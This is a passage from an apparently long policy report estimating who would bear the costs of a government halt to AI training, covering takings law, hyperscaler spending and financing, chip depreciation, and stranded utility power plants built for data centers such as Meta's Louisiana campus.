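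If officials left the chips alone and banned one use of them, the owner would have a much weaker claim. Courts usually weigh the three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978): how much value the owner lost, how far the rule upset the reasonable expectations behind the investment, and what kind of government action it was. Owners usually lose, and the Supreme Court has upheld land-use rules that cut a property's value by about 75 percent and, in one case, by more than 90 percent. A training ban that cut the campus's value by a quarter, or $7.4 billion, would be a much smaller percentage loss.

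An owner whose property lost all its value might cite *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), in which the Supreme Court required compensation when a rule removes all economic use of land. But the Court also warned owners of other kinds of business property that new regulation might make it worthless, and chips fall into that category. The land and buildings would normally keep some value, at least as a warehouse.

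The federal government has shut down an industry before. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that miners and equipment would go to more useful work. The owners sued, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) the Supreme Court held that the government owed them nothing because it had not occupied the mines or taken their equipment. Although the order was issued in wartime, and a court might be less willing to accept a halt based on a disputed forecast of danger, the case is a closer precedent for an AI halt than any wetlands case.

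In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A data center moratorium of a year or two would therefore probably be safe from a takings claim, though a permanent ban on an owner's only plausible use of a site would be riskier.

Federal encouragement could matter under the *Penn Central* test. Owners would argue that the government urged them to build, lent them money and hurried their permits, so they reasonably expected to be allowed to use what they built. The government could easily weaken that argument for investors who have yet to build by stating now, in its leases, loan documents and permits, that training may be restricted later.

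Under federal law, these claims for money normally go to a specialized court that awards compensation but does not suspend the policy, so the halt could go ahead even if the litigation lasted ten years. Companies would probably also ask other courts to block the halt, arguing that the government lacked authority. They might succeed against an improvised executive order.

### How much did federal help add?

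Washington is responsible only for the construction that its help caused. The value of that construction is *K*₁ − *K*₀, where *K*₁ is the value of the assets that exist with federal help and *K*₀ is the value of those that would have existed without it.

Nobody has measured *K*₀, but the timing of companies' investment plans suggests that it is large. In early 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta told investors they would spend more than $300 billion that year, mostly on data centers. Stargate, the $500 billion venture led by OpenAI and SoftBank, approved its first project in March 2025, according to the Atlantic Council. These plans came before the July 2025 order and tax law, and the 2026 permitting law came too late to explain any of the data centers now standing. Companies may still have built partly because they expected Washington to help.

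The tax break probably increased chip purchases somewhat. If each 1 percent fall in the cost of chips led companies to buy 1 to 3 percent more of them, a 2.6 percent subsidy would raise purchases by about 3 to 8 percent, though this range is only illustrative. Zwick and Mahon (2017), in *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior*, found that earlier versions of the write-off raised investment in eligible equipment by 10 to 17 percent relative to other equipment, but that small firms responded far more than big ones. Hyperscalers are among the largest firms. For much of the boom, they also could not get enough chips or power at any price, and a subsidy mostly raises prices when supply is that tight.

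Federal loans vary in how much they influence the projects they fund. Constellation announced the Three Mile Island restart, with Microsoft as its customer, 14 months before it received the federal loan, so the loan probably made the project cheaper but didn't determine whether it happened. The Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan is stronger evidence of federal influence. Its owner bought it to dismantle it, then decided to restart it with the help of a $1.52 billion federal loan guarantee. But Palisades sells its power to rural cooperatives, so its restart does little to make AI harder to halt. The government bought its stake in Intel with money it had mostly already promised as grants.

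Washington has also held the buildout back. The Trump administration blocked wind farms that would have supplied a grid that is short of power.

Faster permitting could matter more than money, because waiting for power is the tighter constraint. *Map shows where permitting bill could spur new data centers* (Gibbs, 2026) cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research showing that new grid connections commonly take four to seven years in places with little spare capacity. If, for example, companies finished 10 gigawatts of data centers a year and federal action brought every project forward by two years, 20 more gigawatts would be standing when a government decided on a halt, even if the country would eventually have built the same total either way.

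That effect would take time to appear, because agencies are still rewriting their procedures and a long transmission line takes years to build even after it is permitted. The 2026 law will probably have led to few new data centers by the time a president takes office in January 2029, but it could have led to many more by the 2033 inauguration.

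## How much capital is committed, and how long does it keep its value?

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent just over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent more than $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year.

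| Company | Capital expenditure, third quarter of 2026 | Company's forecast for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | about $220bn |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | $195bn–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | about $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | $135bn–145bn |

Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. Its finance chief said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

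The companies have not yet given figures for their 2027 spending, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four could reach $1 trillion. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that analysts expect $1.2 trillion across the technology industry, up from $790 billion in 2026. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce of more than $1.5 trillion, a rise of 60 percent, but that total covers nine companies, four of them Chinese. Although the totals differ, most of these forecasts imply growth of 50 to 60 percent.

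All these figures somewhat overstate the American AI buildout, because they include spending abroad and on things other than AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for only $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, so much of it appears in the budgets of the companies that build for them.

### Spent, owed and announced

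The larger numbers in the news usually include purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy chips, servers, buildings or electricity later. These commitments stay off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reviews the companies' filings for the end of September.

| Company | Purchase commitments | Leases that have not started | Purchase commitments due soon |
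|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $924.4bn | $130.5bn | $213.4bn within 12 months |
| Meta | $454.5bn | $355.7bn | $167.3bn by the end of 2027 |
| Amazon | $254.4bn | $164.9bn | $77.9bn by the end of 2027, for property and equipment only |

The first two columns add up to about $2.3 trillion, and the last to about $460 billion, a fifth as much. Neither sum is exact, because the companies count differently. Where a price or quantity can vary, Alphabet uses the contractual maximum, while Meta and Amazon use the minimum. Alphabet includes open purchase orders, and Amazon leaves out routine orders that it can generally cancel. The sums also include some money that has little to do with AI, such as Alphabet's and Amazon's payments for films and other content, and Meta's for headset parts.

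Microsoft does not publish a comparable total. The Financial Times counted nearly $1.5 trillion of purchase commitments at six hyperscalers, plus roughly $1.5 trillion of lease obligations, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Alphabet's commitments reached $811 billion at the end of June (Chang, 2026, *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion*), up about 14 percent in three months.

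Companies could still cancel much of what they plan. Amazon has signed contracts for at least $63.9 billion of property and equipment in 2027, but it expects to spend more than $220 billion. So contracts cover less than a third of its likely 2027 spending, although backing out of the rest would probably cost it something.

A halt would not automatically cancel the contracts. Paying rent on a data center would still be legal under a ban on training, so a court might well hold the tenant to the lease. But if the government banned the sale of advanced chips, suppliers could not deliver them and most of the payments would never fall due. The chipmakers would then bear much of the loss.

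A halt could also increase what some companies owe. Meta has promised up to $14.7 billion for cloud capacity over five years, but it owes less if the provider sells that capacity to another customer. If a halt reduced everyone's demand at once, the provider would have difficulty finding one.

Announcements are much less reliable than contracts. In late 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of about $1.4 trillion in commitments over eight years. A few months later OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The shorter period explains only part of the difference. Nvidia announced plans in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and in February 2026 it settled on $30 billion.

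Adding up announcements also counts the same dollars several times. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy about $300 billion of computing from the software and cloud company Oracle. Oracle has to buy chips to provide that computing, and the chipmaker reports Oracle's order too.

Operators have usually spent less on projects under construction than the price tags suggest. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), computing equipment makes up most of the cost of an AI data center, and the chips typically arrive at the end of construction. A halt announced while the buildings were still empty would therefore strand much less money than one announced a year later. This may change as operators sign longer contracts with fixed delivery dates, which could leave them with warehouses full of chips.

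### Where the money comes from

For most of the boom, the hyperscalers paid for data centers out of their profits, but that is becoming difficult. The four companies' combined free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure) was $62.4 billion over the 12 months to September, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion.

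Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter was 121 percent of the cash its business generated, according to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of stock. Meta plans to raise cash by selling a new class of non-voting shares, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

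Companies also move data centers off their balance sheets. The best-known example is Meta's campus in Louisiana, which it financed in October 2025 with Blue Owl, an investment firm that specializes in private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks). It works like this:

1. Meta and funds run by Blue Owl set up a joint venture to own the campus. The funds own 80 percent of it and Meta owns 20 percent.
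2. The joint venture borrowed about $27 billion by selling bonds. The asset manager Pimco bought roughly $18 billion of them.
3. Meta will rent the campus for four years at first, with options to stay longer. The rent pays the bondholders.
4. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years, it has to make up a shortfall in the campus's value, up to a cap.

Suppose the guaranteed value were $25 billion when Meta left, and the campus could be sold for only $15 billion. Meta would owe the joint venture $10 billion, or less if its guarantee were capped below that, and the investors would lose whatever Meta didn't cover. The structure takes the debt off Meta's books but leaves Meta with much of the risk. If a halt came in the campus's first years, Meta would take losses before the bondholders did, unless Meta were in financial trouble.

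Meta has a similar stake in a project in Texas. Fitzgerald puts the expected cost of both projects at $41 billion, of which Meta has agreed to invest 20 percent, or $8.2 billion. Meta will start paying rent in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029.

Smaller companies borrow against their chips. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, raised $7.5 billion this way in 2024 from lenders led by Blackstone and Magnetar. The lenders could seize the chips if CoreWeave failed to pay, and they also relied on its contracts with customers. They wanted repayment within about five years, before the chips had lost most of their value. This protects lenders reasonably well when one borrower fails and others still want its chips, but a halt could reduce the borrower's income and the value of the chips at the same time.

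Suppliers also finance their customers. Nvidia's investment in OpenAI helps OpenAI pay for computing that runs largely on Nvidia chips. AMD, a rival chipmaker, offered OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing if it bought enough AMD chips. According to its quarterly filing, Alphabet has a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which it owns a minority stake (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). These deals can make commercial sense, since a supplier may know its customer's prospects better than a bank does. But they make demand look more independent than it is, and they spread a customer's losses to its suppliers.

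Alphabet has also provided $98.5 billion in guarantees and similar backing for other companies' data centers and power equipment. If the tenant of one of those data centers stops paying, Alphabet may have to pay instead. Alphabet therefore carries part of the risk that seems to lie with small data center companies.

### Who would take the losses

Shareholders would lose money first if AI revenue fell short. They include founders and employees of AI companies, pension funds, and anyone with an index fund in a retirement account. Bondholders would lose money only if a company couldn't pay or a guarantee didn't fully cover the debt, which is unlikely for Alphabet or Microsoft and more plausible for a company that owns little except chips.

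Pension funds and insurers could also lose money as lenders. Pimco invests on behalf of both. CDPQ, which manages public pension money in Quebec, took part in the 2024 loan to CoreWeave. Insurers like data center bonds because they are long-term and pay slightly more than ordinary corporate debt. Private credit funds disclose little about their holdings, so it is hard to tell how much pension and insurance money would be at risk.

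The risk also varies across the industry. Wang and Chen (2026) concluded in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, published in May, that AI was a real technological revolution with bubbles in some areas. They worried more about speculative data center projects, highly valued model developers and application companies with thin profits than about the largest chip and cloud companies, which had substantial revenue. If they are right, a fall in revenue would bankrupt some weak companies long before it threatened the strong ones.

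On October 29, 2026, Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13 percent, the worst day in their history, wiping out $500 billion in market value. Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled, but investors worried about slower growth in its search business, its spending and its negative cash flow. Amazon's shares fell about 7 percent after it reported results that evening. Microsoft's had risen about 4 percent the day before, so investors were still distinguishing between companies.

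A broader fall followed. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, dropped 5.5 percent on November 5, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction. An index of chipmakers lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

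Alphabet's one-day loss in market value was nearly four times its capital expenditure for the first nine months of the year. Share prices include the profits that investors expect from data centers and models that do not exist yet, so a halt could cost shareholders far more than the value of the chips and buildings it affected. But the sell-off was a poor test of the bonds, leases and guarantees, because those depend on whether companies can keep paying, and the largest companies were still profitable.

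### How long does a chip last?

Around 2020, the large cloud companies depreciated their servers over three or four years. By 2023, Alphabet and Microsoft had moved to six. Meta chose five and a half years in 2025. Amazon moved to six in 2024, then went back to five for some of its servers in 2025 because AI technology was changing quickly.

The number of years over which a company chooses to write off its chips greatly affects its reported profits. A company that buys $30 billion of chips reports a cost of $5 billion a year if it writes them off over six years and $10 billion a year if it writes them off over three, though it has spent the same cash either way.

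Companies have yet to record much of the cost as an expense. Alphabet spent $132 billion on capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026 but recorded only $22 billion in depreciation. A company starts depreciating an asset when it is ready to use, and Alphabet had $145 billion of assets still in construction or assembly.

Critics think the official useful lives are too long. The best known is Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash. In November 2025 he argued that AI chips stay useful for two or three years and that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. His argument is mainly that old chips become uneconomic to run, rather than that they break. Nvidia releases a much better chip every year or two, and eventually an old chip earns less than a new one could with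 the same electricity and space.

Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate their chips over four to six years because they have seen chips last that long, and that chips it released in 2020 were still heavily used. CoreWeave's chief executive said that when a contract for H100 chips, a 2022 model, ended, the company immediately rented them out again at 95 percent of the original price. Both sides had money at stake, since Burry had bet against Nvidia's shares.

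Rental prices are better evidence than either side's opinions. In 2023 an H100 rented for about $4.70 an hour, and for around $8 when supply was shortest. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that the price on one-year contracts fell to about $1.70 by October 2025, then rose to about $2.35 by March 2026. Over three years, that is a decline of about 21 percent a year from $4.70, or about 34 percent a year from $8.

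A chip's resale value should fall faster than its rent, because the buyer also gets fewer remaining years of use. Rental prices are therefore consistent with a 20 percent annual loss of value only if the $8 price was a brief anomaly and old chips keep working for a long time. The 2026 recovery suggests that Burry's estimate of two or three years was too short, at least during a shortage. He could still be right in a glut, because operators would switch off their least efficient chips first.

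A halt could change how quickly chips lose value. If it stopped companies from designing or selling better chips, existing ones would have less competition and might lose value mainly through wear. In 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 220 interruptions from faulty chips or their memory. That rate is equivalent to about 9 percent of the chips a year, though many of the faulty chips could probably be repaired. If a halt instead destroyed demand, chips would lose value much faster.

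### What is left when spending stops

A short chip life affects politics because it determines how much there is to defend. Write *I* for what companies invest this year, *g* for the yearly growth in investment, and *d* for the share of its value that the stock of chips loses each year. Last year's investment was *I*/(1 + *g*), and a fraction (1 − *d*) of it remains. The year before that adds another, smaller term, and so on:

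*S* = *I* × [1 + (1 − *d*)/(1 + *g*) + ((1 − *d*)/(1 + *g*))² + …]

The series adds up to

*S* = *I* × (1 + *g*)/(*g* + *d*)

If investment grows by 50 percent a year and chips lose 20 percent of their value a year, the stock of chips is worth about 2.1 years of current investment (1.5/0.7). Companies bought almost half of it, by value, in the past 12 months. If they then stop buying, the stock keeps 80 percent of its value after one year, 64 percent after two and 51 percent after three. If chips lose 40 percent a year, which is closer to the critics' view, the stock is worth 1.7 years of investment and loses half its value about 16 months after buying stops.

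So lock-in from chips fades quickly, but only if companies stop buying them, not if they merely slow down. If investment stopped growing, the stock would keep rising until it was worth five years of investment (1/0.2). In the 50 percent growth case, investment would have to fall by more than 57 percent before the stock started to shrink. In a Goldman Sachs model cited by Wang and Chen, AI investment rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. That is about 16 percent a year, much slower than today's growth, and it would leave a stock worth 3.2 years of a much larger annual investment.

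Buildings and grid connections fade far more slowly. About 65 percent of Alphabet's technical investment in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, and 35 percent on data centers, which it writes off over 7 to 40 years. Suppose a company with that mix invests $100 billion a year, growing by 50 percent, and its buildings and power equipment lose 4 percent of their value annually. Then it stops investing:

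| Years after investment stops | Chips and networking | Buildings and power equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $139bn | $97bn | $237bn |
| 2 | $89bn | $90bn | $179bn |
| 4 | $57bn | $83bn | $140bn |
| 10 | $15bn | $65bn | $80bn |

After one presidential term, the company's assets are worth about 40 percent less, and most of the remaining value is in the assets easiest to use for something other than AI.

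Only an unusual policy or a crash would produce this decline, because companies could keep buying chips under a data center moratorium or under a halt that allowed inference.

### The fiber boom

AI investment is easy to compare with the telecommunications boom, because only a tiny share of American fiber was in use after the crash. Global Crossing, which owned undersea cables, had $12.4 billion of debt when it went bankrupt in January 2002. Nearly two years later, a Singaporean company bought 61.5 percent of it for $250 million. Shareholders and lenders lost almost everything, but the cables still worked, and the new owner could sell capacity cheaply because it had paid so little.

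The fiber glut grew worse when engineers learned to send many more colors of light down each strand, which let the same fiber carry far more data. AI companies face a similar risk. Meta told investors that it expects its Muse AI to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If usage grows less than efficiency, the industry will need fewer chips than it has ordered.

The AI buildout differs from the fiber boom in two large ways. Most of the fiber was idle, whereas the hyperscalers still can't meet demand and have other profitable businesses, which Global Crossing lacked. Fiber also lasts for decades, so a strand that nobody needed in 2002 could still carry video in 2012, but a chip that sits idle from 2026 to 2032 will be worth very little by then. After a comparable crash in AI, people who bought the assets at a discount would get several good years from the chips at most,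 and the lasting value would be in the buildings and their grid connections.

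## Who pays for the power plants if demand falls?

The power plants that companies are building for AI will outlast several generations of the chips they power. Contracts for the electricity usually last 10 to 20 years, but a gas plant runs for 30 or more, a transmission line for 40 or more, and a nuclear reactor can run for 60. Meta's first lease on its Louisiana campus lasts four years and its first power contract lasts 15 years, while the local utility's gas plants should run for at least 30.

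If AI demand fell, somebody would still have to cover the power plants' costs for their remaining years. The Atlantic Council warned in 2025 that the remaining electricity customers would pay. That is broadly right for plants owned by regulated utilities, but when an independent power company owns the plant, its shareholders and lenders take the loss.

### How a utility gets its money back

In Louisiana, as in many states, each area has one electric utility, and a state commission decides what it may charge. The utility recovers the cost of a plant in five steps:

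1. It asks the commission to certify that the public needs the plant.
2. If the commission agrees, the utility raises money from lenders and shareholders and builds.
3. When the plant opens, its cost enters the "rate base", which is the total investment that the utility has not yet recovered.
4. Each year the utility collects part of the original cost, its running costs and taxes, and a return on whatever remains in the rate base.
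5. The commission divides the total among households, shops and factories, and it becomes part of the price of electricity.

The yearly charge for a plant, without fuel, is

*R* = *F* + *D* + *rB*

where *F* is fixed running costs and taxes, *D* is the slice of the original cost recovered that year, *B* is the balance not yet recovered, and *r* is the allowed return. None of these terms shrinks when a big customer leaves.

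Suppose a utility spends $3.2 billion on gas plants for a data center, writes the cost off evenly over 30 years and earns 7 percent a year on the remaining balance. After five years, $2.67 billion remains. Leaving out *F*, the charge for the following year is the $107 million write-off plus 7 percent of $2.67 billion, or about $293 million. If the data center leaves and owes nothing, the utility asks to collect that $293 million from its other customers. If a million households together pay 40 percent of it, each pays just under $10 a month.

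An exit fee of $1 billion would reduce the household's share to about $6 a month. If the utility could also sell the plants' spare capacity for $100 million a year, the share would fall below $3. The stranded cost is therefore the unrecovered balance minus both the exit fee and what the plants are worth to other users.

Shareholders can lose money too. Commissions may refuse to let a utility charge customers for spending they judge imprudent, or for a plant that nobody uses, as some did with canceled nuclear plants. But regulators often let utilities recover the money. When states opened power generation to competition in the late 1990s, many added a surcharge to bills to pay for plants that could no longer compete.

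### Meta's ten gas plants

Entergy Louisiana, the state's largest utility, plans to build ten 754-megawatt gas plants for Meta. The state commission approved three of them by a vote of 4 to 1 in August 2025, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). The commission plans to vote on the other seven on December 16, 2026, but opponents have asked a judge to stop the vote, according to Hawkins's *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (2026).

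| | Three approved plants | Seven proposed plants |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 2,262 megawatts | 5,278 megawatts |
| Estimated cost when proposed | $3.2bn | $12.9bn |
| Cost per kilowatt | about $1,400 | about $2,450 |
| Power contract | 15 years | 20 years |
| If Meta leaves early | A fee that does not cover the full cost | A fee meant to cover unrecovered costs, except for plants Entergy keeps |

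Consultants to the commission's staff said that under the first contract, Meta's minimum bills cover "100% of the cost of these three new generators". Union of Concerned Scientists' *Entergy Doesn’t Want Louisianans to Know* objects that Meta will pay a "substantial portion" only if it signs for another 15 years, to 2056. Both can be true, because the minimum bills can cover the whole yearly charge during the contract, which lasts only about half the plants' life. If the plants' cost is written off over 30 years, $1.6 billion would remain when the contract ends.

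That remainder may not be a problem if Meta stays for the full 15 years. Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025) shows that, before Meta came, the utility expected to need four new generating units between 2041 and 2044. The plants built for Meta would become available at about that time and could be used instead of those units. A departure in 2030 would be much worse, because Entergy would have the spare plants more than a decade before it expected to need them.

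The same settlement protects Entergy fairly well. It declares the construction prudent in advance, treats the plants as serving all customers, and entitles Entergy to a reasonable opportunity to recover its prudent costs. If Meta leaves, Entergy must try to get the most value from the spare capacity and ask the commission how to use the termination fee. The commission can still stop Entergy from recovering money it wastes during construction. This matters because, as Hawkins (2026) reports in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar*, one of the first project's three plants is over its original budget.

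For the seven proposed plants, the best public account comes from an opponent. Two groups fighting the plan hired the energy consultant Edward Burgess, and Burgess (2026), in *Direct Testimony and Exhibits*, went through the contract and Entergy's calculations, though the public version hides many of the figures. Meta's contract would run from 2028 to 2048. Entergy wants to write off four of the plants, in Richland Parish, over 20 years and the other three, in Pointe Coupee Parish, over 32. They would open between March 2030 and June 2031. Even write-offs from those dates would leave the following balances:

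| Date | Four Richland plants | Three Pointe Coupee plants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2031 | $6.6bn | $5.6bn | $12.2bn |
| End of 2035 | $5.2bn | $4.9bn | $10.1bn |
| End of 2040 | $3.4bn | $4.0bn | $7.4bn |
| Mid-2048 | $0.7bn | $2.7bn | $3.4bn |

*Meta Hides Data Center Info* (Arbaje, 2026) gives an estimate that matches the last figure. Arbaje works for one of the groups. The earlier figures matter more for a halt. Chips bought in 2031 would have lost most of their value by the end of 2035, while more than three quarters of the power plants' value would still be on the books.

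Meta's minimum charges would cover the yearly cost of the plants during the contract, and its termination fee is supposed to cover the costs Entergy has not recovered. Burgess worries most about a clause on "retained generators", which says that if Meta leaves early, Entergy can ask to keep some or all of the plants for its other customers. Meta's fee would not cover the plants Entergy keeps, so the other customers could have to pay for them. Entergy would have a good reason to ask, because a plant it keeps stays in the rate base and continues to earn a return, unlike one it sells or dismantles.

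Entergy says such plants have value of their own and that it would have built them anyway. This is plausible for one or two plants but hard to believe for seven. The commission appears to have some say over the choice, but it has no criteria. Burgess wants a rule that other customers pay nothing for a retained plant until 2048, when the contract would have ended. That would put much more of the risk on Entergy's shareholders.

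Burgess is less convincing about Meta's ability to pay, because Meta earns its money from advertising and a halt to AI development would leave most of that business intact. Entergy does rely on a guarantee from the parent company, since its contracts are with subsidiaries, Laidley LLC for the first project and Evest LLC for the second. Burgess notes that collecting on the guarantee could take a lawsuit, and that the insurance against default would at first last only three to five years. But the payment terms matter more than Meta's ability to pay, and because much of the contract is confidential, outsiders can't tell whether a government halt would excuse Meta from its minimum payments.

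Earthjustice's *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms LLC* asked the commission to examine whether the Louisiana campus's new financing weakens the protections the commission approved for the first three plants. A short lease doesn't by itself release Meta from a longer power contract, but it makes leaving the site easier.

Fuel costs are a smaller gap in the protections for other customers. Bloomberg Government's *Entergy, Energy Transfer Sign Gas Supply Agreement in Louisiana* (2025) describes a 20-year contract to reserve pipeline capacity for projects like Meta's, starting in February 2028. Entergy has to pay for the reserved capacity even if it goes unused. It recovers such costs, along with major maintenance of about $10 million a year per plant, through a fuel charge on every customer's bill. Meta's share of that charge depends on how much electricity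 it uses, and its minimum bill doesn't include the charge. If Meta used less electricity, other customers would pay a larger share.

Entergy says the seven plants will leave its other customers better off by $1.97 billion over 20 years if Meta renews and by $991 million if it doesn't. The smaller benefit is only 3.5 percent of the $28.5 billion total cost, and Entergy tested no scenario in which Meta uses less power than forecast. Correcting one spreadsheet error changed the estimated benefit by about 100 percent.

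Arbaje contrasts the 3.5 percent with an 11.7 percent rise in the cost of the first project, from $3.96 billion to $4.42 billion including transmission. The comparison is a little unfair because the 11.7 percent applies only to construction costs, which are just part of the $28.5 billion. The contract for the seven plants also passes prudent overruns on to Meta. But the final adjustment is not due until about 2035, and if Meta left before then, other customers could pay some of the overrun.

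When a new president takes office in January 2029, the first three plants would be open or nearly open. The other seven, if the commission approves them, would be in the middle of construction. An early halt could still save some of the money for those seven, but by 2033 Entergy would have spent all of it.

### What large-load tariffs cover

Meta and Entergy negotiated their terms privately, but several states now publish standard terms, called large-load tariffs. These make a very large customer pay a minimum bill or exit fee even if it uses less power than planned. Ohio's regulators approved one for the utility AEP Ohio in July 2025, and Virginia's approved one in November 2025 for Dominion, whose territory includes the world's largest cluster of data centers. Louisiana has no comparable tariff, but the "Lightning" fast track it adopted in December 2025, which Entergy is using for the seven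 plants, sets minimum terms for each deal.

| | AEP Ohio | Dominion, Virginia | Louisiana fast track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | New data centers above 25 megawatts | Customers of 25 megawatts or more with steady demand, from 2027 | New or expanding loads with a signed contract |
| Length | Up to 12 years, including 4 to build up demand | 14 years | At least 15 years, with an option to renew |
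| Minimum payment | 85 percent of contracted demand | 85 percent for power lines, 60 percent for generation | At least half the fixed cost of the new capacity |

AEP Ohio also charges an exit fee if a customer cancels its project. Its tariff protects against a narrower risk than the others because the company owns power lines but not power plants. In Ohio, independent companies build the plants and risk their own money.

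Dominion does own plants, so its 60 percent minimum is more informative. If Dominion wrote off a plant over 30 years and a data center signed for all of its output but used none, the customer's minimum payments over 14 years would cover 60 percent of 14/30 of the plant's original cost, or 28 percent. Other users would have to cover the remaining 72 percent. This is a worst case, because in practice Dominion spreads its generation costs over the whole system and could sell the spare output. But a tariff that protects other users well when a data center opens two years late can still leave most of a plant's cost uncovered after a permanent halt.

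Federal rules deal mainly with the grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power, while states have traditionally controlled retail prices and the building of power plants. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting loads above 20 megawatts to the transmission system, under which those customers would pay for the grid upgrades they need. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM, which runs the grid in 13 mid-Atlantic and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., to write rules for data centers located beside power plants. How well the cost rule in the December 2026 permitting law protects other customers will also depend on how FERC applies it.

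*How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* (Tran, 2026) describes a compact in which Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Oracle, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the White House that they would pay the full cost of the new generation and transmission their data centers need. They also agreed to sign long contracts so that households would not pay if projects underperformed. If Meta applied the compact strictly in Louisiana, it would cover the plants' remaining cost even after leaving. But the compact isn't binding, and the commission's staff had already tried and failed to get a termination fee that covered the full cost of the first project.

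### How much of the demand is real?

Even without a halt, new power plants may lack customers, because some of the data centers they are meant to serve may never materialize. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) collects the main national forecasts. Data centers used about 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023. One forecast for 2028 ranges from 6.7 to 12 percent, and one for 2030 ranges from 9 to 17 percent. The difference between the low and high ends of the 2030 forecast is roughly 40 gigawatts of continuous demand, equal to the full output of more than 50 plants of the kind Entergy is building.

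Utilities' forecasts tend to be high, partly because of double counting. The consultancy Grid Strategies found in November 2025 that utilities together expected about 90 gigawatts of new data center demand by 2030, while market analysts expected about 65. A developer that plans to build one data center may ask several utilities for a connection to see which can provide it soonest, and each utility counts the request. In Texas, large users had asked for more than 200 gigawatts by late 2025, over twice the state grid's record demand. A Texas law passed that year requires such users to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state and pay at least $100,000 for a study.

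AEP Ohio's list of proposed data centers fell from more than 30 gigawatts to about 13 after the new tariff required developers to make financial commitments. This suggests that many of the requests were not serious, although some developers may have moved their projects to other states or decided to generate their own power.

Louisiana's regulators have less information about how much power Meta will use. Entergy relied on Meta's own forecast. An administrative law judge ordered Meta to answer opponents' questions about its power demand and jobs, but the commission overruled the judge three to one (McEwen 2026, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*). In July 2026, Meta was reported to be planning to sell spare computing power to other companies. Burgess reads this as a sign that Meta may need less than it expected, though the sales could equally help keep the site busy.

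Some projected data center demand is speculative, which weakens the claim that a halt would strand power plants. If a utility built a plant for a data center that was never going to open, the plant was at risk even without a halt, though its owners would have a strong incentive to blame the halt.

### Plants at the company's own risk

Some developers avoid the utility by supplying a data center directly from a plant "behind the meter," meaning on the customer's side of the utility's meter. In 2025 the pipeline company Williams agreed to build about 400 megawatts of gas plants in Ohio for about $1.6 billion, to supply Meta this way under a 10-year contract. If Meta stopped paying, the loss would fall on Williams and its lenders rather than on Ohio's households.

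Off-grid plants are harder to reuse because each has only one possible customer, and connecting one to the grid could take years. The owner might do better to move the turbines, if they are small enough and someone else wants them. A halt could therefore destroy a larger share of an off-grid plant's value than of a utility plant's, but upset far fewer voters.

Many other plants are in between. If Microsoft stopped buying power from Three Mile Island, for example, Constellation would lose the higher price Microsoft pays, but it could still sell the power to others.

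### Could somebody else use the electricity?

Whether a plant built for AI becomes a stranded asset depends largely on its location. In a region short of power, other customers would want its electricity. Tran reports that Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent watchdog, blamed data center demand for $9.3 billion in higher power costs in a single year. Some analysts put part of the blame on PJM's forecasts, which have been wrong before. Even so, if the data centers stopped using power, prices in PJM would probably fall, and customers could gain from a halt. The case for emergency orders that keep old coal plants running would also weaken.

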